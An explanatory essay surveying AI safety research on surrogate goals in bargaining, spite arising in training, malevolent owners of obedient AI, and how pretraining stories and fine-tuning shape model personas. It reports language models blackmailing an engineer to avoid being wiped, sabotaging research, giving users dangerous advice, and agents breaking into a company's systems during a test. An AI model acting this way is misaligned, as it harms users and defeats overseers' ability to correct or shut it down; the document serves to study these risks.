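*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a small commercial case. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob loses customers.

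Bob can prevent the damage by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. He tells the agent to consider it just as bad for Alice to burn $100 as to spend it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of getting her way as before. Suppose the agent gives in to six threats out of ten, Alice always carries out the threats it refuses, and each advertising campaign would cost Bob $500. Without the surrogate goal, ten threats would cost him $2,000 in damage, on top of whatever he conceded. With it, he concedes just as much, but the four refusals cost him nothing.

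The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, and Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar, his decoy. In Baumann's example, a woman who fears death threats makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. He notes that people can't easily change their own goals like this, though the fury some feel at flag burning may be a loose equivalent.

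A surrogate goal has to meet several conditions at once:

- It must not distract the agent when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of that size practically never occur, so preventing them takes no effort.
- A single act must not violate both goals. "Prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate for someone afraid of dying, because a death threat would violate both.
- It must leave room to raise the stakes. If larger spheres are worse, a threatener who wants more pressure can promise a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.
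- The threatener must believe in it. Once the agent has adopted the goal, though, it has a reason to keep quiet about it, since publicity invites threats.
- It should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If burning money were easier than buying advertisements, Bob would face more threats. If it were harder, Alice might punish him for adopting the goal, and she would aim the punishment at something he really cares about.

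The last condition is hard to meet when neither side knows exactly how undesirable or attractive the other finds each threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this as a key obstacle. Larger groups add another problem. If members of a family adopted unrelated surrogate goals, a threatener might go back to death threats, because one death threat would still frighten the whole family while a threat to make a sphere would frighten only one member.

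### Testing a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and Riché's team tried giving language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money as a threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally serious threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Two other methods worked about equally well. One trained the model further on its own responses to ordinary threats. In the other, the model first decided whether a message threatened the surrogate goal, then rewrote any such message as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

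Hiding the original matters because a model that can detect that a threat is harmless may be less likely to give in to it. Alice would then do better to threaten Bob's business instead.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent. Further training changed them by about 9 per cent, and a simple prompt changed them by more than 10 per cent when the model could not reason first.

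These results show that current techniques can produce the right responses in simple cases. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. Real targets can also hire lawyers, call the police or run advertisements of their own, and the equivalent reply to someone burning money isn't obvious. The experiment also had no actual threatener, so it couldn't test whether one would switch targets. In this version Alice has no reason to switch, because the agent cares equally about both threats. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against his business.

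### Agreeing to a safer game

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that leaves no party worse off. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates another kind with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each can keep going or swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, they can't agree on who should give way, but they may still be able to agree on a safer version of the game.

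In this version, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both have already committed to doing whatever their agreement prescribes for that pair of notes. The table shows the value of each result to the first driver, then to the second.

| Choices | Ordinary game | Safer game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
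| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, which is worth −2 to each on average. With any other pair of notes, the second driver makes a large concession that he would never make in the ordinary game. The concession gives the first driver 8, and she gives him back 3, 4 or 5 of that.

Every number in the safer game is half the old number plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same choices with the same relative stakes and have no reason to play differently. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also make deals with outsiders, on terms that depend on what the players write, safe improvements exist in almost any game where one player's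 gain isn't always the other's loss.

This assumes that the parties can make binding promises and will treat games with the same structure alike. If AI systems can inspect each other's code, they may be better at making binding promises than governments are. No one knows whether they would use this ability to bargain more safely or to make more convincing threats. An agent that could credibly refuse every threat might not need surrogate goals, but two agents that each bind themselves never to back down can still end up carrying out their threats.

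### How training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts vengefulness and hostility toward a particular group as kinds of spite and describes several ways that training might favour them.

The simplest way this could happen is through competition. Suppose two AI agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. If developers keep the agents that score the most points, they will discard an agent that does this, because it ends with 9 instead of 10. But if they keep whichever agent beats its rival, they will keep this one, because it wins 9 to 7. After thousands of such contests, the surviving agents may have learned to harm rivals only when it helps them win, or to value the harm itself, and developers could not tell which from the scores.

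Spite can also benefit an agent because others fear it. People are more careful with someone who will ruin himself to get even, so training might favour an agent that really is spiteful. An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their grudges. Or it may learn a sensible rule for punishing cheats and apply it where it makes no sense.

Excessive punishment could escape notice during training. A group of agents might all follow the rule "cooperate, but if anyone cheats, punish them forever". If the threat works so well that nobody cheats, nobody carries out the punishment, and the developers never see how harsh it is. An agent that would stop punishing after a day gets the same score as one that would never stop. The difference appears only after release, when somebody cheats for the first time.

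Humans may have gone wrong in a similar way. Revenge probably evolved because it discourages attacks, but the post cites evidence that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. It suggests that doctrines of eternal torment may be an extreme example.

Spite makes conflict more likely even when nobody wants suffering. If a fight would make an agent lose 4 units and its rival lose 10, an ordinary agent would avoid it. An agent that counted half of its rival's losses as its own gains would value the fight at 5 − 4 = +1, and would start it. A strong enough preference of this kind could also lead an agent to harm others when there was nothing to fight over.

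Developers could address these causes by selecting agents on their own scores rather than on whether they beat their opponents, rewarding them for helping others, replacing some contests with cooperative tasks, and looking for situations that bring out vindictive behaviour. But an agent that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit, and there is a small risk that rivals would offer worse terms to a well-meaning AI if they thought it less likely to retaliate.

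It is harder to say whether any of this would last. The post's proposals matter most if developers fail to control an AI's goals in general, but it is unclear why they could then still control this one. *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes tests for spite, vengefulness and a tendency to punish too harshly, but Taylor is fairly uncertain whether findings from present models will apply to much more powerful ones. Taylor also points out that technical fixes would do little for an AI that faithfully obeys its owner, because such an AI would already remove any spite its owner disliked, and an owner who wanted a spiteful AI would refuse the fix.

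### Cruel people with obedient machines

Most of the reasons to expect indifference from a machine don't apply to the people who control it. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider what a cruel person might do with an AI that obeyed every order. They focus on the traits psychologists call the dark tetrad: sadism, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and Machiavellianism (manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends).

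Their main evidence comes from dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and had their loved ones watch. Hitler ordered that the men who tried to kill him in 1944 be hanged with piano wire, and according to Albert Speer he watched the film of their deaths over and over.

Even so, these men eventually died, and while they ruled they depended on thousands of soldiers, guards and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or plant a bomb. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had possessed an obedient superintelligence and the technology to upload his own mind. Either man would have needed no human helpers and might have ruled forever, with nobody to restrain him. Such a ruler would resemble Daly in "USS Callister", except that anyone alive could be his victim.

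Althaus and Baumann caution that war, ideology and political collapse also cause atrocities, and that biographers may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who killed millions. They consider the evidence fairly weak that malevolent leaders worsen broader dangers such as arms races and extremism. It is also unclear how often a sadist with unlimited power would want billions of victims, since Hitler's film was of particular men who had tried to kill him.

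A vengeful ruler may be more dangerous in this respect than one who simply enjoys pain. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on measuring malevolent traits, stresses that they can coexist with sincere moral beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism, and Hitler gave moral reasons for his vegetarianism. A ruler convinced of his cause could punish every unbeliever without enjoying it.

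The essay also cites survey results. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, 16.7 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. In a German survey from 2021, roughly 12 per cent said they take revenge for serious wrongs.

These answers show that spiteful and vengeful wishes are common, but not that a sixth of humanity would build a virtual hell. Someone who agrees with the first statement may be thinking of one person who abused her as a child, and some people tick boxes carelessly or as a joke. Other answers understate these wishes, because people tend to hide unattractive traits, and those who would do the most harm with power have the strongest reason to lie.

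On a website that offers a similar test, about 3 per cent of people gave sets of answers that, by the essay's standard, would be concerning in someone with influence over very powerful AI. If 20 people had a realistic chance of controlling such a system, and they answered like the website's visitors, there would be about a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them gave such answers. Ambitious people may well be worse than average. Most people who give such answers would never torture anyone, so the figure doesn't measure the danger, but it is a reason to limit what any one person can do with an AI.

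Althaus and Baumann would like tests for candidates for high office and heads of companies that a clever liar can't cheat, perhaps based partly on what former colleagues say. The forum entry *risks from malevolent actors* says they also suggested screening people before anyone emulates their brains. No such test exists yet, and a government that had one might use it to disqualify its opponents. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours says that work on the subject could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

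Some people who study sadism worry that their work could make matters worse. Few people are likely to think of creating suffering on a cosmic scale, but essays explaining how it could happen might give the idea to someone who would want to do it. Publicity might instead help people recognise cruelty in a leader before he gains power. Historical evidence on whether cruel traits became more common after they became well known would help settle this, but the researchers have so far only listed it as a question for future work.

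## Language models that have read the stories

Essays about cruelty might give ideas to a sadist, and they also end up in the text that language models learn from. Developers build these models in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. During post-training, they teach it to behave like a helpful assistant. The pretraining text is likely to include plot summaries of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", research papers about dangerous AI, and a lot of writing by and about people who hated one another.

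Language models are trained on these stories, which complicates the argument that a dangerous AI would be indifferent. That argument works best for a machine that starts with no human traits. A language model can summarise Ellison's plot, so it has learned to describe malice. It is less clear whether a model could come to act on what it has learned, and whether stories about machines matter more than everything people have written about human cruelty.

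### The model that praised AM

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes the examples as 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with an unlabelled security flaw. To test whether the model could describe its own habits, the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code and its alignment with human values. It gave itself 15 out of 100 for security and 40 for alignment. The researchers then asked it about other subjects.

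When a user said they were bored, the model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it gave her a recipe for muffins with antifreeze. It listed Hitler and Goebbels as dinner party guests. According to Futurism, it also expressed admiration for AM, the machine that "kept five alive to torture for eternity out of spite and hatred".

The fine-tuning examples contained no Nazis or fictional computers, so the model must have learned about both during pretraining. Fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to write as someone who would approve of them. Its choice of dinner guests suggests it grouped AM with other villains because they were wicked, not because AM is also a machine.

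The praise is much weaker evidence of what the model would do. The model gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, but only 5.9 per cent on a larger set. AM is consistently malicious, whereas Evans pointed out that the same model sometimes gives a nice answer and sometimes a malicious one, and called the answers "not coherent".

Other training data had similar effects. The same team trained a model on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and it suggested scams and theft to people who wanted to make money quickly. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. These models gave malicious answers about 40 per cent of the time, and their answers were more coherent than those of the first team's models.

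### Characters inside a model

Many researchers explain these results in terms of personas, bundles of correlated traits that a model can take on as a character. In human writing, a person who recommends poisoning a husband is likely to have other malicious opinions. A model that predicts text well learns which traits go together, so training it to show one can bring out the rest. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that fine-tuning on either insecure code or incorrect medical advice strengthened a "misaligned persona" that the model had learned in pretraining. The researchers could reverse the change with more fine-tuning.

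*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a broader version of this idea, the persona selection model. It holds that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out one of them and refines it into the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this. It studies persona vectors, which are directions in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each direction corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or evil, and shifting the numbers along it makes the model's writing show more of that trait. The researchers found that these directions form early in pretraining, and that later training refines them without erasing them.

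If they are right, a well-behaved assistant still contains most of what it would need to portray a sadist. A model needs some idea of cruelty to help a crime novelist or to recognise a request for help with torture, so this isn't a fault in itself. The danger is that some later change might make the assistant portray a sadist when nobody has asked it to.

### Dark traits from a questionnaire

Researchers can deliberately bring out an unpleasant character in a language model with very little training. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They paired each statement with whichever extreme answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", indicated more of the trait. The smallest training set had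 36 statements.

They then tested the models with a different questionnaire, some moral dilemmas and a game that rewards lying. In one kind of dilemma, the harmful act is wrong whether judged by duties or by consequences. The original models endorsed it 22 per cent of the time, and those with Machiavellian training 54 per cent. Models with narcissistic training told an average of 1.62 selfish lies in three opportunities, up from 1.03. Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores for the dark traits.

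One of the tests Lulla and her colleagues used comes close to measuring sadism, although they did not train any model to be sadistic. It measures "affective dissonance", which includes feeling joy at someone else's pain, and a lower score means more of it. The original models averaged 4.64 out of 5. Machiavellian training lowered the average to 2.39, although the statements in that training set were about manipulation. The persona explanation predicts this result, because people who manipulate others are also more likely to enjoy other people's misfortunes. The researchers found the same connection in a survey of 318 people.

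A model that reports pleasure at other people's pain may only be answering the questionnaire as a sadistic person would. The results also varied widely between models. Because somebody trained these models to be unpleasant on purpose, the study is better evidence of what a malicious owner could do than of what might happen by accident. It does suggest that stories about machines aren't necessary to make a model unpleasant, because the questionnaires describe only human vices.

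### Anthropic's science-fiction hypothesis

Anthropic has made most of the case that fiction about AI in particular matters. In 2025 the company reported tests in which models from across the industry played an AI working for an invented organisation. In one test, the AI learns from its email that a man called Kyle is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. Many models tried to use the affair to blackmail him.

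In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for why Claude 4 did this. Its training in good behaviour might have rewarded such conduct by mistake, or its training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. They favour the third explanation, that the safety training had a gap. Almost all of it consisted of conversations, whereas in the test Claude was reading email and using software tools. They suggest that in situations the safety training doesn't cover, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. They think it most likely learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction.

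One piece of evidence comes from a related test that gives the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". The researchers infer that the name "Claude" evokes the character they had trained, while under another name the model relies on its general expectations about AIs. Even when the AI was called Claude, the rate of misbehavior was still fairly high.

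If stories about hostile AIs had taught the model to misbehave, stories about well-behaved ones might teach it to behave better. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write plainly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not designed to resemble the tests, and they totaled 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. The researchers trained one model on the stories and then on ordinary conversations, and another on the conversations alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

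Combining stories with other documents about the constitution produced the largest improvement they report for this approach, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In another experiment they added about 12,000 stories to the documents. Many of the stories were about characters who set healthy boundaries or stay calm in difficult conversations. Misbehaviour fell to between a third and three-quarters of the rate with the documents alone. Later training by reward did not undo the improvements.

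The stories' share of the drop from 65 to 19 per cent is unknown, because the model also trained on the documents. The experiment with stories alone avoids this problem, but its comparison model did not go through that stage of training, so stories about kind human beings might have worked just as well. The researchers say they are unsure what a story needs in order to help, and they say any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

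They also did not test whether hostile stories caused the blackmail. They started with models that had already finished pretraining, so they could add good examples but not remove bad ones. Adding good examples could reduce the blackmail even if hostile stories had not caused it. Another of their remedies used no science fiction. They trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises people who face ethical dilemmas, and average misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. That result fits the idea of a gap in safety training very well, but gives no reason to think that science fiction had filled the gap.

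The blackmail also has little to do with malice. Kutasov and colleagues quote the model's reasoning, which is that being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal, and that using the affair is the most effective way to prevent this. The quoted reasoning contains no grudge against Kyle. If the model was following a story, it was one closer to *2001*, in which HAL kills to avoid disconnection, than to Ellison's.

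### Taking the stories away

To find out how hostile stories affect a model, somebody has to train one without them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closest in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where they pretrained several small language models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving the developers or resisting shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training. The researchers wrote extra documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not about those drawn from a textbook.

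| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Very little, after filtering | 31% | 22% |
| The usual mixture, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| The usual mixture, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, so something in the usual mixture was making the model's choices worse. But this experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the stories, because the filter removed far more than fiction. It discarded any page that named one of 32 fictional villains, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, named OpenAI, contained a technical term such as "LLM", or mentioned a robot together with a word like "dangerous". The list of villains could hardly have included AM, because the filter ignored capital letters and would have discarded every page containing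 the word "am". In total, the filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, including safety research and ordinary news.

The effect also shrank after all the models had gone through the same post-training. The ordinary model then chose the bad action 35 per cent of the time and the filtered one 31 per cent. The model with extra documents about badly behaved AIs chose it 27 per cent of the time, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But when the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time.

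Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, but fiction was a poor source of them here, although it had helped in Anthropic's experiments. Tice and colleagues rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a virtuous AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These novels helped far less than short documents about how AIs behave in dangerous situations. The documents had the advantage of resembling the test questions, and most of a novel is about something other than its AI. Anthropic's models were also more capable and may have been better at drawing a general lesson from a story.

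The researchers also gave their models a personality test with questions such as whether it would be all right to destroy someone's business as payback. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The researchers think it answered closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. Filtering also didn't stop the model from turning nasty, as GPT-4o had, when the researchers fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice and similar material. After training on the medical advice, the filtered model wrote that everyone must follow traditional gender roles without question.

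That last result is the best evidence so far about what would happen if AI companies removed stories like Ellison's from their training text. A model trained on almost no text about evil machines could still adopt an unpleasant character, presumably because its training text included so much about unpleasant people.

### Which characters a model copies

A flawed hero in the training text may influence a model more than a villain does. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper, still sounding friendly, begins to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another AI play a user asking for help in new situations. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations when the user became rude, and in none when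 the user stayed polite. In one conversation, it first suggested sensible precautions for a tripping circuit breaker, then recommended that the user bypass it.

Hurting a rude user looks more like retaliation than Claude's blackmail does, because it serves no other purpose. The model learned this behaviour from fewer than 2 per cent of the stories, all of which were about humans.

In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees. A model instructed to be dismissive picked up more of the dismissive characters' habit. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that a persona takes on traits mainly from characters who resemble it.

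AM is very unlike a helpful assistant, so on this evidence an ordinary chatbot would learn little from him. HAL should be more of a concern, because he is courteous and competent before he begins killing the crew. AM would have more influence on a persona that was already hostile, so Ellison's story might affect how a model misbehaves more than whether it does. The experiments didn't test this. Their stories had no machines, and the researchers used a small, concentrated set of stories late in training, which may have a different effect from one story among billions of pages.

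What a model learns from its reading can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose ships according to a charter of fair rules, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then trained it on 8,192 practice examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first.

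This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by training it on uplifting stories. It is mildly reassuring about hostile stories, whose influence may be just as easy to override. But it also means that a developer could not rely on a model's pleasant conversation as evidence that it had learned what the uplifting stories were meant to teach.

### Role-play and lasting goals

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies whether writing about bad AI produces bad AI, thinks the effect is probably real. But in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical". The article describes one possibility, role-play, in which a model given a prompt that resembles a story about a scheming machine continues as that machine because that fits the pattern. On this account, the model has no lasting goal, and a different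 prompt would produce a different character.

AM's cruelty depends on its wanting the same thing for 109 years. Suppose that tormenting someone took a ten-step plan, and that a model wrote as a villain 20 per cent of the time, independently at each step. It would complete the plan about once in ten million attempts. At 40 per cent, the rate for the models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it would succeed about once in ten thousand. But the steps would not be independent, because a model's earlier output becomes part of the text it continues, and a model that has begun as a villain is more likely to go on as one. Fine-tuning also changes the model itself, so its effects last from one conversation to the next. Even a short performance as a villain can do real harm.

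A science fiction writer who read the Transformer article objected that stories are the wrong place to look for a cause. Fictional machines resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal, the writer argued, and real machines will resist for the same reason. This explains blackmail and sabotage well, and it means that when a model behaves like a machine in a film, the resemblance is little evidence that stories caused the behaviour. But it would not explain torture for its own sake, which serves hardly any other goal, nearly as well. If a model ever showed a persistent wish to hurt people, it would more likely have come from what the model learned from human writing than from strategy.

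So far there is no good evidence that any real system has such a wish. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that agents which had broken into a real company's systems during a test were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk studies malicious personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk used to focus its experiments on conflict between AI systems and on measuring traits that might lead them to cause suffering during one. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, it now also considers AIs that might want to cause suffering without any conflict. It is therefore paying more attention to sadism, spite and a readiness to punish, and to how these traits arise and how developers could steer models away from them.

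The organisation's main reason is that a misaligned AI would be much worse if it were malicious than if it were indifferent to people. Suppose that one misaligned AI in a thousand would be malicious. Research that halved this proportion would prevent as much deliberate torment as research that halved the chance of misalignment, and it might be much easier. But it would not stop the other 999 from killing everyone, which is why most safety researchers have different priorities.

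The organisation also gives a more practical reason for studying personas. No particular route to an s-risk stands out as likely, and nobody can experiment on AI systems that don't exist yet, so it wants to learn things that would be useful in many futures. Researchers can study personas now, and personas seem to predict how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover.

This assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in a footnote that its picture of the assistant as a recombination of characters from human writing probably fits training on instructions better than training that rewards a model for getting checkable answers right. Developers now rely heavily on the second method. As more of a system's behaviour comes from pursuing rewards, what it has read may shape its character less, and it will matter more whether those rewards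 favour spite, as they could in some kinds of competition.
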